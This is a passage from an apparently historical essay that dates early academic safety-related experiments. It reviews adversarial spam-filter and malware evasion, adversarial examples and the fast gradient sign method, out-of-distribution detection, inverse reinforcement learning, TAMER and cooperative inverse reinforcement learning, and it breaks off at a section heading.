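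Roytburg and Miller's study is still a useful warning against reading too much into go-betweens. The best-connected 1% of authors lay on 58% of the shortest paths between safety and ethics researchers, but the figure was still 52.9% when Roytburg and Miller shuffled the "safety" and "ethics" labels at random. Most of the concentration therefore came from the shape of the network, in which a few people have many co-authors, and would have appeared however they had divided the authors. They also classed 51% of the authors with at least two papers as mixed, which makes the division look less clean than the headline figure does. Nobody seems to have run the same test on academic machine learning and the alignment community.

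### Separate groups or one network

Sociologists have begun to look for a description between these two. The Columbia students call AI safety a "trading zone", in which different kinds of institution exchange knowledge, money, computing power and legitimacy while staying independent. A 2026 conference paper, *A World in which AI Evaluates AI*, uses the same phrase and describes researchers with "hybrid credentials" who connect the academic and commercial worlds. Both accounts fit the period since about 2015 fairly well. The students found that institutions of the same kind had only a very slight overall tendency to work together, which is hard to reconcile with the idea of two separate groups linked by a handful of intermediaries.

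Before 2015, by contrast, the two groups mostly ignored each other and had different founders, funders and places to talk, though the evidence is thinner because the students' network only starts that year. Some of this separation may have lasted. Transformer reports complaints from language-processing researchers that newcomers to mechanistic interpretability do not engage with mainstream venues and so rediscover existing methods.

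Rediscovery also happened within the academic group, as Biggio and Roli's complaint about newcomers from neural networks shows. Kuhn identified communities by their shared literature and dense communication. By those standards, the people who attacked spam filters, the roboticists who inferred rewards and the neural-network researchers who altered photographs probably belonged to different communities. If so, "academic machine-learning safety" is a category that historians put together later. This weakens the academic group's claim to priority at the first-experiment threshold, since a collection of many communities is more likely to contain an early experimenter than one small community.

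Physics may be a better comparison. Kuhn notes that there was no physics community until the middle of the nineteenth century, when parts of two communities, mathematics and experimental natural philosophy, merged. Asking when physics became experimental would make little sense for the years before the merger, since one of those communities had been experimental all along. AI safety may have a similar history, with CHAI and the company laboratories as early places where the groups mixed. The merger is still incomplete, given the forum culture that Ahmed and colleagues describe.

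P4 therefore holds up reasonably well until about 2015 and becomes doubtful after that. This need not undermine the priority claim, because the academic experiments it relies on came earlier. The alignment community's turn to empirical work is harder to date if it came after 2015, since a few people who belonged to both groups could change the date by years. A careful historian would calculate the date twice, once counting Christiano, Steinhardt, Hendrycks, Krueger and CHAI as part of the alignment community and once excluding them.

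## Experiments on robustness and anomaly detection before they were called safety research

The academic half of the comparison depends on the premise that university researchers were running experiments early on. Robustness research is easier to date than anomaly detection because a series of well-documented papers runs from junk email in 2004 to image recognition in 2014. The record for anomaly detection has more gaps.

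### Spam filters, 2004–05

Many spam filters of the early 2000s used a method called naive Bayes. Such a filter gives every word a weight, positive if the word is more common in spam and negative if it is more common in legitimate mail. It adds up the weights of the words in a message and blocks the message if the total is too high. Spammers soon found that they could get an advertisement through by adding enough words with negative weights.

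In *Adversarial Classification* (2004), Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues wanted to spare engineers from rebuilding spam filters by hand each time spammers learned to beat them. They treated the problem as a game in which each side knows everything about the other. They proved that one restricted version of the game always has an equilibrium, a pair of strategies where neither side gains by changing its strategy alone. They left the general case open and tested a simpler version on real email.

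One of their two collections held 2,412 legitimate messages from a linguistics mailing list and 481 spam messages. An ordinary naive Bayes filter missed 94 of the spam messages. When a simulated spammer could add up to 20 words to each message, the filter missed all 481, while a filter adjusted to account for the spammer's best strategy missed 93. When the spammer could only swap words for synonyms, the ordinary filter missed 408 and the adjusted one missed 164.

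The recovery from 481 to 93 is less impressive than it looks, because Dalvi and colleagues wrote both the attack and the defence, and gave the defence a correct description of the attack. On its own, that result would be close to an illustrative simulation. But they also ran the two sides against each other for several rounds, and the filter's performance kept flipping between two values. This surprised them at first and they had to work out why, which is a good sign that it was a real, if small, experiment. The cause was that padding words stop looking innocent to the filter once spammers overuse them. The spammer then drops them, and a round later they look innocent again.

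In *Adversarial Learning*, Lowd and Meek (2005) called it unrealistic to assume that spammers have perfect knowledge of the filters they face. They asked how much a spammer could learn by sending test messages to an account behind the filter and watching which ones arrived. For filters that add up word weights, they proved that a spammer can always find a disguise that changes at most twice as many words as necessary, using a manageable number of test messages.

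They then tried the method on two filters. In more than half of the successful runs, the disguise required at most 17% more change than the minimum, and it never required more than 50% extra. The proof assumes the spammer can change anything the filter looks at, but in the trials the search began by changing only words in the body of a message. In 16.3% of the runs against one filter and 27.6% against the other, those changes did not identify any word that affected the verdict, so the attack could not start.

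The most realistic of these early tests is in a companion paper from the same year, Lowd and Meek's *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters*. They trained a naive Bayes filter and a maximum-entropy filter on 500,000 messages that Hotmail users had labelled by hand. Both filters add up weights, but they set them differently. Lowd and Meek tested the filters on messages from other users that arrived in early May 2004, after the training data ended. The table gives the number of added words that would get half of the blocked spam through and, in brackets, the number of test messages the spammer needed.

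| Attack | Naive Bayes | Maximum entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Educated guesses from public word lists | 112 (0) | 149 (0) |
| First good words found by testing | 59 (3,083) | 20 (4,262) |
| Best good words found by testing | 29 (61,982) | 9 (68,987) |

Several results were counterintuitive. Adding random dictionary words made a message look more like spam, probably because so much spam already contained them. The maximum-entropy filter missed 31% less spam than naive Bayes under normal conditions, but a spammer who could send test messages could beat it much more easily. Retraining on padded messages restored both filters to roughly their original performance, though this test favoured the defence because the spammer kept using the old word lists. Lowd and Meek wrote that they "assume (and hope!)" that filters can adapt faster than spammers.

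Like security researchers, they justified publishing work that could help spammers by arguing that studying the weaknesses of existing classifiers is "the only way to fix them in the future".

### Attacks on nonlinear classifiers

In a filter that adds up weights, a given word always has the same effect, so one list of good words works on every message. Nonlinear classifiers, in which the effect of one feature depends on the others, looked safer, and according to Biggio and Roli this idea was becoming popular around 2010. In 2013 Šrndić and Laskov seemed to confirm it. They built a nonlinear detector for malicious PDF files and attacked it as aggressively as they could, but succeeded on only 0.025% of the files. They said they had no rigorous explanation and guessed that the nonlinear transformation was too hard for an attacker to invert.

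*Evasion Attacks against Machine Learning at Test Time* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, 2013) showed how an attacker could get a malicious file past a classifier. The attacker computes the gradient, which measures how a tiny change in each feature would affect the classifier's score. The attacker then changes the file slightly in the direction that makes it look most harmless, and repeats both steps until the file passes or reaches a limit on how much it may change.

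In a toy demonstration, Biggio and colleagues altered a handwritten 3 until the classifier labelled it a 7. They then used 500 malicious and 500 harmless PDF files. An attacker can easily add objects to a PDF but can rarely remove any without breaking it, so they allowed only additions. A linear support vector machine, a common classifier that separates two classes with a flat boundary, almost always failed after five to ten additions. Nonlinear versions took somewhat more. Neural networks at first seemed much more robust, largely because the gradient was close to zero for most malicious files, which left the attacker with no direction to follow. The attack worked far better when the researchers added a term that pulled each file towards known harmless ones. An attacker who could not see inside the classifier did nearly as well by training a copy on only 100 samples.

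Šrndić and Laskov later used this attack to show that nonlinear PDF detectors were vulnerable after all. The episode is a clear case of empirical work, because researchers measured something, drew a general conclusion from it, and gave up that conclusion when a better experiment contradicted it. Biggio and Roli conclude that surviving an attack designed for a different kind of classifier is weak evidence of safety from a stronger attack. They are recounting their own group's success and clearly want credit for it, but the published results support their account of the order of events.

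Biggio and colleagues said they did the work to find out whether popular classifiers could be trusted in security applications. The regional government of Sardinia provided part of their funding.

### Adversarial examples in deep networks

Szegedy and colleagues reached the same phenomenon by a different route in 2013, while trying to understand what deep networks, which pass an input through many layers of simple computing units, had learned. According to Biggio and Roli, the team searched for the smallest change that would make a network misidentify a picture and expected to see altered backgrounds or object shapes, but the changes they found were almost invisible.

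Szegedy and colleagues looked for the smallest change to a picture that would make a network give it a chosen wrong label, while keeping every pixel within its normal range. They tested AlexNet, a leading image recogniser at the time, a much larger network trained on images from YouTube, and several small classifiers of handwritten digits from MNIST. MNIST is a standard collection of 60,000 training and 10,000 test images, each 28 by 28 pixels. For every picture they tried, they report finding a change that worked.

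Random noise lowers a classifier's accuracy far less than changes designed to fool it. On a scale where black is 0 and white is 1, designed changes averaging about 0.06 per pixel reduced a digit classifier's accuracy to zero. Random noise more than ten times as strong made the digits hardly readable, but a classifier still got 51% of them right.

To test whether the alterations were quirks of one network, Szegedy and colleagues split the MNIST training images in half and trained separate networks on each half. Pictures altered to fool a network from the first half caused 5.9% errors in a network from the second, compared with 2.4% for random noise of similar size. When the alterations were scaled up to 0.1, they caused 43% errors, compared with 2.7% for noise. Much of the effect was therefore specific to the network under attack, but a substantial part carried over to a network trained on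 none of the same images.

They presented this as a puzzle about generalisation, a trained model's ability to handle new examples. They asked how a network that does well on pictures it has never seen can fail on pictures that look identical to ones it gets right.

The difference in motive affected what each group measured. Someone studying a network's stability naturally looks for the smallest change that alters its answer. Biggio and Roli point out that an attacker will instead want the classifier to be as confidently wrong as possible, within whatever limit applies. They therefore recommend plotting accuracy against the strength of the attack. This can reverse a ranking, because the classifier that scores best on ordinary inputs may be the first to lose its accuracy as attacks get stronger.

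### The fast gradient sign method

Finding each of Szegedy and colleagues' alterations took a lengthy search. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, replaced the search with a single step, the fast gradient sign method:

**η = ε · sign(∇ₓ J(θ, x, y))**

- **x** is the original input, such as the list of pixel values in a picture, and **y** is its correct label.
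- **θ** stands for the network's parameters, the numbers it acquired in training.
- **J** is the network's loss on x, given the correct label y.
- **∇ₓ J** is the gradient of the loss with respect to the input. It has one entry per pixel, giving how fast the loss would rise if that pixel got slightly brighter.
- **sign** keeps only the direction of each entry: +1 if brightening the pixel raises the loss, −1 if darkening it does, and 0 if neither has any effect.
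- **ε** is the largest change allowed to any one pixel.
- **η** is the resulting alteration. The attacker adds it to x.

Every pixel moves by the same small amount, in whichever direction increases the network's error. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that this works because networks behave largely linearly, so many tiny effects add up.

Suppose a linear classifier multiplies each of the 784 pixels in an image of a digit by a weight of either +0.1 or −0.1 and adds up the results. It classifies the digit as a 7 if the total is positive and as a 3 if it is negative. A certain picture of a 3 scores −1. An attacker raises each pixel with a positive weight by 0.02, a fiftieth of the range from black to white, and lowers each pixel with a negative weight by the same amount. (Assume that no pixel is already at its limit.) Each change raises the score by only 0.02 × 0.1 = 0.002, but all 784 together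 raise it by 1.568, to +0.568, so the classifier labels the picture a 7.

In general, the score grows by ε × m × n, where m is the average size of a weight and n is the number of pixel values. A colour photograph 224 pixels square has 150,528 values, so the same tiny change to each would move the score by about 301. Random noise has much less effect because most of the changes it makes to the score cancel. If the attacker moved each pixel of the 784-pixel digit up or down by 0.02 at random, the score would typically move by only about 0.06.

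Goodfellow and colleagues tested the method on MNIST with ε = 0.25. They also tried a defence called adversarial training, which trains the network on both ordinary digits and digits freshly altered to fool its current version. The table gives the error rates on altered digits. A maxout network is a type of neural network that did very well on MNIST at the time.

| Classifier | Training | Errors on altered digits |
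|---|---|---|
| Linear (softmax) | Ordinary | 99.9% |
| Maxout network | Ordinary | 89.4% |
| Maxout network | With random noise of the same size | 86.2% |
| Maxout network | Adversarial | 17.9% |

With adversarial training, maxout networks misclassified less than 1% of unaltered digits, slightly fewer than without it. Goodfellow and colleagues saw this improvement as one of the method's main attractions, along with the explanation itself. The noise result is an important control because it shows that not just any disturbance during training would have helped as much.

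An ε of 0.25 is a quarter of the full brightness range, so these changes are visible. People can still read the digits because each pixel is roughly either ink or blank paper. Much smaller changes are enough for photographs. GoogLeNet, a leading image recogniser, gave a picture a different label after a change of 0.007, about the smallest step an ordinary image file can record. The 17.9% figure measures resistance to this one attack only. Biggio and Roli describe another defence, distillation, that later failed when attackers worked out their alterations on a substitute model.

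The linear explanation held up less well than the method. *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (2016) described the explanation as generally accepted, and *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) later tested it directly. The kind of network it tested divides its possible inputs into regions and behaves linearly within each one. If the explanation were right, a picture and its altered version should lie in the same region. They lay in different regions, and the network's behaviour changed more often along the path of the attack than in a random direction. The sum in the example above is exact for a linear classifier but at best an approximation for a deep network.

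### Inputs that nobody tampered with

Inputs can also differ from the training data even when no one intends harm, a problem called distribution shift. Dalvi and colleagues checked for it in passing in their spam research. They trained their filters on the linguistics mailing list, tested them on a quite different collection of email, and found the results only marginally worse. Such a test measures how much a shift harms performance, whereas anomaly detection is meant to detect the shift so that a person or another system can step in.

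Anomaly detection is older than deep learning. Some systems for protecting computer networks flag unusual traffic, and Biggio and colleagues cite a 2006 paper on attackers who evaded them by disguising malicious traffic as normal. Speech researchers worked on the related problem of how far to trust a recogniser's output. A 2016 bibliography lists work on confidence measures for neural speech recognisers from as early as 1997. These references show that researchers were working on the problem early, but they provide little evidence of how well the early methods performed.

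In *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) worried that classifiers often fail silently, giving a wrong answer with high confidence. Their example was a medical system that confidently diagnoses a difficult case when it should hand the case to a doctor.

Most neural classifiers end with a step called softmax, which turns the network's raw scores into probabilities that add up to 1. Hendrycks and Gimpel proposed using the highest of these as a measure of familiarity. In symbols, the rule is to flag an input x if

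**maxₖ p(y = k | x) < t**

where p(y = k | x) is the probability the classifier gives to category k, and t is a threshold that the user chooses. Suppose a classifier gives a picture a 55% chance of being a cat, 30% a dog and 15% a fox. The highest probability is 55%, so a threshold of 70% would flag the picture.

The probabilities are poor guides to real confidence. When Hendrycks and Gimpel fed random noise to a digit classifier, the highest probability it assigned to any digit averaged 91%. The method relies on this top probability usually being even higher for real digits.

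They evaluated the rule using AUROC, which doesn't require choosing a threshold. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen familiar input gets a higher score than a randomly chosen unfamiliar one, so guessing gives 50% and perfect separation gives 100%. They also reported a second measure that accounts for how common unfamiliar inputs are. The table shows some of the AUROC results.

| Training data | Unfamiliar inputs | AUROC |
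|---|---|---|
| Small photographs in 10 categories (CIFAR-10) | Photographs of scenes | 95% |
| Small photographs in 100 categories (CIFAR-100) | Photographs of scenes | 91% |
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | Printed characters | 85% |
| Film reviews | Product reviews | 95% |
| Posts from 15 newsgroups | Posts from 5 other newsgroups | 75% |
| Newspaper text, labelled by part of speech | Tweets | 80% |
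| Newspaper text, labelled by part of speech | Blog posts | 61% |
| English speech | Chinese speech | 85% |

The same rule caught ordinary mistakes well, with an AUROC of 97% for MNIST and 93% for CIFAR-10. It did worst on blog posts, and Hendrycks and Gimpel attributed this to blog posts being closer in style to newspaper text than tweets are.

Another experiment suggests that the rule mostly detects confusion in the classifier, and detects unfamiliar inputs only indirectly. Background noise raised the error rate of one of their speech recognisers only from 29.69% to 30.43%. Since the noise hardly confused the recogniser, the softmax rule had little confusion to detect, and it averaged 80% across the speech tests. An extra component that they had trained to tell clean recordings from distorted ones averaged 97%, even though the test used a different kind of noise from the training.

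*A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) credits Hendrycks and Gimpel with coining the term "out-of-distribution detection" and says that earlier anomaly detection work on deep classifiers had often used poor or proprietary data. Hendrycks and Gimpel reused public datasets, which made it easy for others to compare methods, and improvements followed quickly. *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (2017) introduced a method that, when set to accept 95% of familiar images, wrongly accepted 4.3% of unfamiliar ones, compared with 34.7% for the softmax rule. Even so, the 2021 survey described the softmax rule as hard to beat as a general-purpose method. The subject still seems active, since noise and outliers were the largest topic in Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh's 2025 review.

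### Dates and motives

The table gives the highest of the five grades that each piece of work reached, and the reason its authors gave for doing it.

| Year | Work | Highest grade | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2004 | Dalvi and colleagues | Toy experiment | Security: stop filters from decaying after release |
| 2005 | Lowd and Meek | Measurement on leading models | Security: find weaknesses in order to fix them |
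| 2013 | Biggio and colleagues | Toy experiment | Security: learn whether classifiers withstand attack |
| 2013 | Szegedy and colleagues | Measurement on leading models | Generalisation: understand what networks learn |
| 2014 | Goodfellow and colleagues | Measurement on leading models | Generalisation: explain the errors and improve accuracy |
| 2016 | Hendrycks and Gimpel | Measurement on leading models | Reliability: know when a model is likely to be wrong |

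A stricter or more generous reader could move Lowd and Meek's paper or Biggio and colleagues' paper by one grade. Lowd and Meek trained their own filters instead of attacking Hotmail's, but their paper gets the higher grade because naive Bayes was the most popular kind of spam filter at the time and their data came from real users. Biggio and colleagues used equally standard classifiers but only 1,000 files.

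For robustness, P1 holds from 2004, or from 2005 if you think Dalvi and colleagues' simulated spammer had too much of the result built in. For modern deep networks alone, the date is 2013. The 2004 date could also move back, since Biggio and Roli mention earlier work in which Matsumoto and colleagues fooled fingerprint readers with fakes made of a plastic-like material. Interest extended beyond the spam papers, and by 2007 the subject had its own workshop at NIPS, one of the main machine-learning conferences. A special issue of the journal *Machine Learning* followed. The word "academic" is a little loose, however, because Meek worked at Microsoft and three Google researchers wrote the 2014 paper.

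The evidence that experiments on anomaly detection came before the safety label is weaker. The references from 1997 and 2006 point to an early start, but the best-documented experiments here date from 2016, when the alignment community was already taking an interest. Hendrycks and Gimpel's paper is good evidence of experimental work on reliability, but they already described estimating when a model is in error as "of great concern to AI Safety" and cited *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which had come out earlier that year.

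## Reward learning and cooperative inverse reinforcement learning

Of the academic work that might support P1, reward learning is closest to the alignment community's interests, because both groups want machines to pursue what people actually want. It is harder to grade than the experiments on spam and photographs because many of the papers combine proofs with experiments and simulate the human with a program.

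### Inferring rewards from demonstrations

Course slides from McGill University (2024) trace the basic problem to 1964, when Kalman posed it for control systems and solved a simple single-input case. Russell raised it for learning agents in 1998. According to *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018), one use he had in mind was modelling human and animal behaviour, which is hard to specify by hand.

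Two years later, in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell worked out which reward functions are consistent with a given pattern of behaviour. There are usually too many to single one out. Even a reward of zero for everything fits any behaviour, because it makes all actions equally good. They therefore looked for the reward function that most clearly separates the observed behaviour from worse alternatives. This search is a linear program, which computers can solve efficiently. Two of their three algorithms require knowing what the agent would do in every situation, while the third needs only a sample of its behaviour.

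They tried the algorithms on simple problems, including a five-by-five grid in which 30% of moves go astray and "mountain car", in which a weak car must rock back and forth to get up a hill. Shaz-5 has since reimplemented both problems in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Experiments*. On problems this small, a researcher can write down the true reward and check whether the algorithm finds it. These tests are closer to illustrative simulations than to experiments, and the paper's main results are mathematical.

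Abbeel and Ng had a more practical motive in 2004. Both could drive, but neither thought he could say exactly how to weigh a safe following distance against, for instance, avoiding frequent lane changes. In practice, people adjusted the reward by hand until the robot behaved properly. From their own work and conversations with engineers, Abbeel and Ng concluded that the difficulty of specifying a reward was holding reinforcement learning back.

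Their method describes each situation s by a list of features φ(s), such as whether the car has just hit another one. It assumes that the expert's reward is a weighted sum of the features, w · φ(s), with unknown weights w. Under that assumption, two drivers whose features add up to the same totals earn the same reward, whatever the weights are. A learner can therefore do as well as the expert without finding out what the expert's weights were. The algorithm works in rounds:

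1. Start with any way of driving and record its average features.
2. Find the weights under which the expert beats everything tried so far by the widest margin.
3. Stop if that margin is very small.
4. Otherwise, train a new driver to earn as much reward as possible under those weights, and go back to step 2.

Abbeel and Ng proved that this stops after a limited number of rounds, and that at least one of the resulting drivers does nearly as well as the expert. The proof does not cover how the method compares with copying the expert, which they tested on a grid of 128 by 128 squares with rewards in a few of its 64 regions. The method needed far fewer demonstrations than three kinds of copying to approach the expert's performance.

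They also built a driving simulator. One of them drove for two minutes in each of five styles, some of them deliberately dangerous. In the "nice" style he avoided collisions, and the learned driver was in collision 0.01% of the time. In the "nasty" style he hit as many cars as possible and was in collision 11.7% of the time, compared with 13.3% for the learned driver. The inferred weight on collisions was negative for the nice style and positive for the nasty one.

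The obvious weakness in the driving results is that Abbeel and Ng chose among the learned drivers by inspecting them and then judged for themselves whether the styles matched. This was still a toy experiment in the sense used here, because the algorithm could have failed to reproduce a style from two minutes of data, but the grid comparison was a better one.

Apprenticeship learning also worked on physical machines. Kathy Ge's University of Toronto slides on Abbeel and Ng's paper list four-legged walking and autonomous helicopter flight among the control problems it helped to solve for the first time. The list doesn't measure how well the method performed, but flying a real helicopter is a harder test than a simulator because researchers can't control the air.

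### People as trainers

A person can demonstrate a task only if they can do it, but many people who can't fly a helicopter could still tell whether one was flying well. *TAMER* (Knox and Stone, 2008) used people's judgements of a program's play to train it at Tetris, and by its third game the program was clearing more than 50 lines on average.

The fuller study of TAMER is Knox and Stone's *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement* (2009). A trainer watched the program on a screen and pressed one key to approve and another to disapprove. The program learned from these key presses to predict the trainer's feedback for any action in any situation, and it always took the action with the best predicted feedback. Ordinary reinforcement learning adds up rewards far into the future, but TAMER uses only the immediate feedback, on the theory that an attentive trainer has already thought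 about the consequences.

Knox and Stone recruited nine people to train programs to play Tetris and 19 to train programs to drive a mountain car. In each group, at least a quarter did not know how to program. The mountain car acted about every 150 milliseconds, too fast for anyone to judge single actions, so the program spread the credit for each of the trainer's key presses over the actions it had taken between 0.2 and 0.6 seconds earlier.

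After two practice runs, the Tetris trainers got their programs to clear an average of 65.89 lines by the third game. A conventional algorithm that Knox and Stone tested cleared about 30 lines after hundreds of games, and the best comparable one in the literature needed about 120 games to reach 50. Given thousands of games, however, other methods cleared hundreds of thousands of lines. Most of the human trainers stopped by the fifth game because they thought they could not improve the program further.

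The mountain-car results were closer. The human-trained agents consistently beat a standard algorithm tuned to learn fast. They beat a version tuned for longer training only in the first five attempts, then performed about as well as it did. The four trainers without a computer science background did at least as well as the other 15. TAMER gets the highest of the five grades, even though the tasks were games, because no theorem implied these results and the evidence came from human participants.

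Others had trained machines with human feedback before. Knox and Stone cite two projects from 2002 that used clicker training, a method of teaching dogs tricks, on robotic and simulated dogs, though neither project measured performance explicitly. They also cite Cobot, a program that adapted its behaviour to the reactions of people in an online community.

Around 2011 and 2012, several groups replaced approval with comparison, asking which of two attempts was better. Christiano and colleagues later reviewed this work, which is called preference-based reinforcement learning. Akrour and colleagues worked on small problems with either a few discrete states or four degrees of freedom, and assumed that the reward was a weighted sum of features they had chosen by hand. Wilson and colleagues generated their "human" answers from the same statistical model that their algorithm used to interpret them,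 so we can learn little about people from the agreement between the two. In 2011, however, Pilarski and colleagues used feedback from an actual person to train the controller of a muscle-operated artificial limb.

### The CIRL game

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues began their 2016 paper with two faults in the idea that a robot could learn human values by watching. First, a robot that infers its owner wants coffee every morning might adopt the same goal and get coffee for itself. This is easy to fix by rewarding the robot when the owner gets coffee. The second fault, which is harder to fix, is that inverse reinforcement learning assumes people act as efficiently as they can, as if nobody were trying to learn from them. Someone who makes coffee efficiently will never show the robot where the spare supplies are, or what to do about a pot left on the hotplate.

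Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL) turns the situation into a game between a human, H, and a robot, R. A CIRL game consists of:

- **S**, the possible states of the world.
- **Aᴴ** and **Aᴿ**, the actions open to the human and to the robot.
- **T**, the probability of each next state, given the present state and both players' actions.
- **Θ**, the possible values of θ, a parameter that describes what the human wants. Only the human observes θ.
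- **R(s, aᴴ, aᴿ; θ)**, the reward in state s when the players choose actions aᴴ and aᴿ. Both players receive it.
- **P₀**, the starting probabilities of the states and of θ, which both players know.
- **γ**, a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less.

The game starts with a randomly chosen state and value of θ. At each step, both players act and observe each other's actions. Neither is rewarded directly for teaching or learning, but they do both because the robot can collect more shared reward if it knows θ.

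Games in which two players hold different information are usually extremely hard to solve, because each player must reason about everything the other might have seen. The first theorem shows that CIRL is easier because it can be converted into a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), a planning problem for one decision-maker in which some facts about the world stay hidden.

To see how, imagine a coordinator who does not know θ. On each turn, the coordinator tells the robot what to do and gives the human a rule covering every possible θ, such as "make staples if you prefer staples, otherwise make paperclips". The human follows the rule using the real θ, and the coordinator learns about θ from the action. Since θ is the only thing hidden from the coordinator, the coordinator only needs to track the state of the world and the probability of each θ. The number of hidden states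 is |S| × |Θ|, the number of world states times the number of possible θs. So the robot can play optimally by remembering how likely each θ is and forgetting the rest of the game's history.

The theorem describes the best the human and the robot could do if they agreed on a complete plan beforehand. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues concede that nobody can program a person to follow such a plan, though they think it might help train people to teach.

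### Why an expert makes a poor teacher

The paper's most interesting theorem concerns apprenticeship, in which the human first demonstrates a task and the robot then works alone. By an earlier theorem, the robot should act after the demonstration as though θ were equal to the average of its remaining estimates. The apprenticeship theorem shows that in some games the human can therefore do better than by simply demonstrating the task well, even if the robot expects an expert.

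The proof uses an example about making office supplies. A paperclip is worth θ to the human and a staple is worth 1 − θ, where θ is drawn uniformly from 0 to 1. The human makes two items, in any combination, and the robot then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each.

If θ = 0.49, a paperclip is worth 0.49 and a staple 0.51. An expert who ignored the robot would make two staples, worth 1.02. The robot would infer that θ is below 0.5, take the average, 0.25, and make 90 staples. If the human instead made one of each, her own items would be worth only 1.00, but a robot that assumed she was acting as an expert would infer that she valued the two equally and make 50 of each.

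| Human makes | Value | Robot's estimate of θ | Robot makes | Value | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two staples | 1.02 | 0.25 | 90 staples | 45.9 | 46.92 |
| One of each | 1.00 | 0.50 | 50 of each | 50.0 | 51.00 |

The human gives up 0.02 and the robot earns 4.1 more. Her second choice is slightly misleading about θ, but much less so than her first.

For any θ below 0.5, making two staples leads to a total reward of 92 × (1 − θ), while making one of each leads to 51. Making one of each is better when θ is above 41/92, or about 0.446. By symmetry, the human should make one of each whenever θ is between 41/92 and 51/92.

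This range covers about 11% of the possible values. Good teaching raises the average total over all values from 69 to about 69.3, a gain of less than half a percent. That is enough to prove the theorem, which is only that such games exist. An experiment could show how much teaching matters in a larger problem.

### The simulated experiment

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues ran an experiment in which a simulated robot watched a simulated human move around a grid. The robot then started from a random position and had to collect reward by itself. The rewards depended on either three or ten features of the grid, and the researchers tested 500 random sets of reward parameters.

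They compared two kinds of demonstration. The expert went for as much reward as possible. The instructive demonstrator chose a path τ by maximising

**φ(τ) · θ − η ‖φ_θ − φ(τ)‖²**

Here φ(τ) is the path's total for each feature, and φ(τ) · θ is the path's reward. φ_θ is the average total the robot would expect for each feature from someone with that θ. The second term therefore penalises paths that would mislead the robot about θ, and η sets the size of the penalty. In one illustration, the expert went straight to the most valuable spot and stayed there, so the robot learned little about the rest of the grid. The instructive path visited both valuable areas.

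Instructive demonstrations did better on all three measures. The main one was regret, the reward the robot lost by not knowing the true θ. Another compared the robot's estimated rewards with the true rewards, and the third compared the behaviour each would produce. On these last two measures, the advantage was larger with three features than with ten.

A follow-up varied how close to perfect the robot expected the human's behaviour to be. Regret was lowest at an intermediate setting, because a robot that expects random behaviour learns nothing from it, and one that expects perfect behaviour cannot tell apart the many rewards that would lead to the same path.

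The simulation had some empirical value, because the teaching rule was an approximation that could have failed and the theorems did not predict where regret would be lowest. A generous reader could call it a toy experiment. But the researchers wrote both players, and they designed the human's teaching rule around the algorithm the robot was running. The differences were highly statistically significant, which means little because the researchers could generate as many cases as they wanted.

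The paper also predicts that experienced users of such systems will shape their demonstrations to teach the system quickly. The study had no human participants, so this prediction went untested.

CIRL is therefore mainly a theoretical contribution. The definition of the game, the reduction and the argument against expert demonstrations would all have held even if the grid experiment had gone badly. Knox and Stone had used feedback from 28 human trainers seven years earlier, and even Abbeel and Ng had used a human driver, although the driver was one of the two of them.

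This makes CIRL weak evidence for the priority claim. It came out in 2016, when by some accounts the alignment community was already turning to experiments, and it cites Bostrom on its first page. It is easier to count as safety research than any earlier work on rewards, but harder to count as an experiment than much of that work. A defender of the priority claim who leads with CIRL therefore has a stronger case for P2 but a weaker one for P1. The reward-learning work of 2004 and 2009 is much stronger evidence for P1.

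### CHAI's follow-up work

A defender could reply that one paper is too small a sample and that CIRL began a research programme that soon became empirical. Researchers at Berkeley published two follow-ups within two years.

*Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment* (Fisac, Gates and colleagues, 2017) replaced the assumption of a perfectly rational human with a model from cognitive science, in which people usually choose better options but sometimes make mistakes. In its simulated kitchen, a human and a robot prepared one of four recipes, and only the human knew which. The table shows how often they made the right recipe. Higher values of β mean the human makes fewer mistakes.

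| Simulated human | Standard IRL | CIRL |
|---|---|---|
| β = 1 | 24% | 29% |
| β = 2.5 | 38% | 70% |
| β = 5 | 46% | 97% |
| Perfectly rational | 71% | 100% |

Fisac and colleagues write that value alignment is possible "not just in theory, but also in practice". They evidently mean that a computer can solve the game, since the cooking task was only simulated. Psychologists had tested the model of human choice on real people, which makes the simulation more realistic than its predecessor. However, Fisac and colleagues assumed that people would behave this way with a robot.

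*An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) reduced the number of options the imaginary coordinator has to consider. Previously, the coordinator had to consider every possible rule for the human. With two ingredients and the option of waiting, the human has three actions, so six recipes allow 3⁶ = 729 rules. Combined with the robot's three actions, that makes 2,187 options on every turn. Malik and colleagues noticed that a planner who already knows how the robot will respond can calculate the human's best action directly, which leaves only the robot's three actions to consider.

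With three recipes, the new method cut the computing time from 395 seconds to 0.11. With four or more, the old method ran out of memory, while the new one finished in under half a second. These results are empirical, but they measure an algorithm's speed and do not show whether CIRL helps anyone.

An appendix to the same paper comes much closer to answering the objection. It describes a "very preliminary" study in which 12 people prepared recipes with two virtual robots, one built on CIRL and the other on ordinary inverse reinforcement learning. Each person worked with both robots, on problems with two to five possible recipes.

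Across all the problems, the CIRL robot's advantage was not statistically significant by the usual standard (p = 0.08). The robot was clearly better with five recipes, but there was little difference with two, three or four. Ten of the 12 participants preferred it, and they rated it higher on every scale. However, the experimenters had told them in advance which robot was a "student" that expected teaching and which was an "observer", and this may have influenced the ratings. Many participants also said they had behaved much the same way with both robots.

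Malik and colleagues call the overall evidence strong, which seems too generous for a study of 12 people, ten of whom had a technical background. Still, the experiment tested human participants, and its results could have counted against the theory, as they slightly did on the simpler problems. In the appendix, the researchers also write that earlier work had shown CIRL's advantage only in theory or in simulation. By their own account, then, the programme first tested human participants in 2018, which is too late to support the priority claim.

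### Learning from human comparisons

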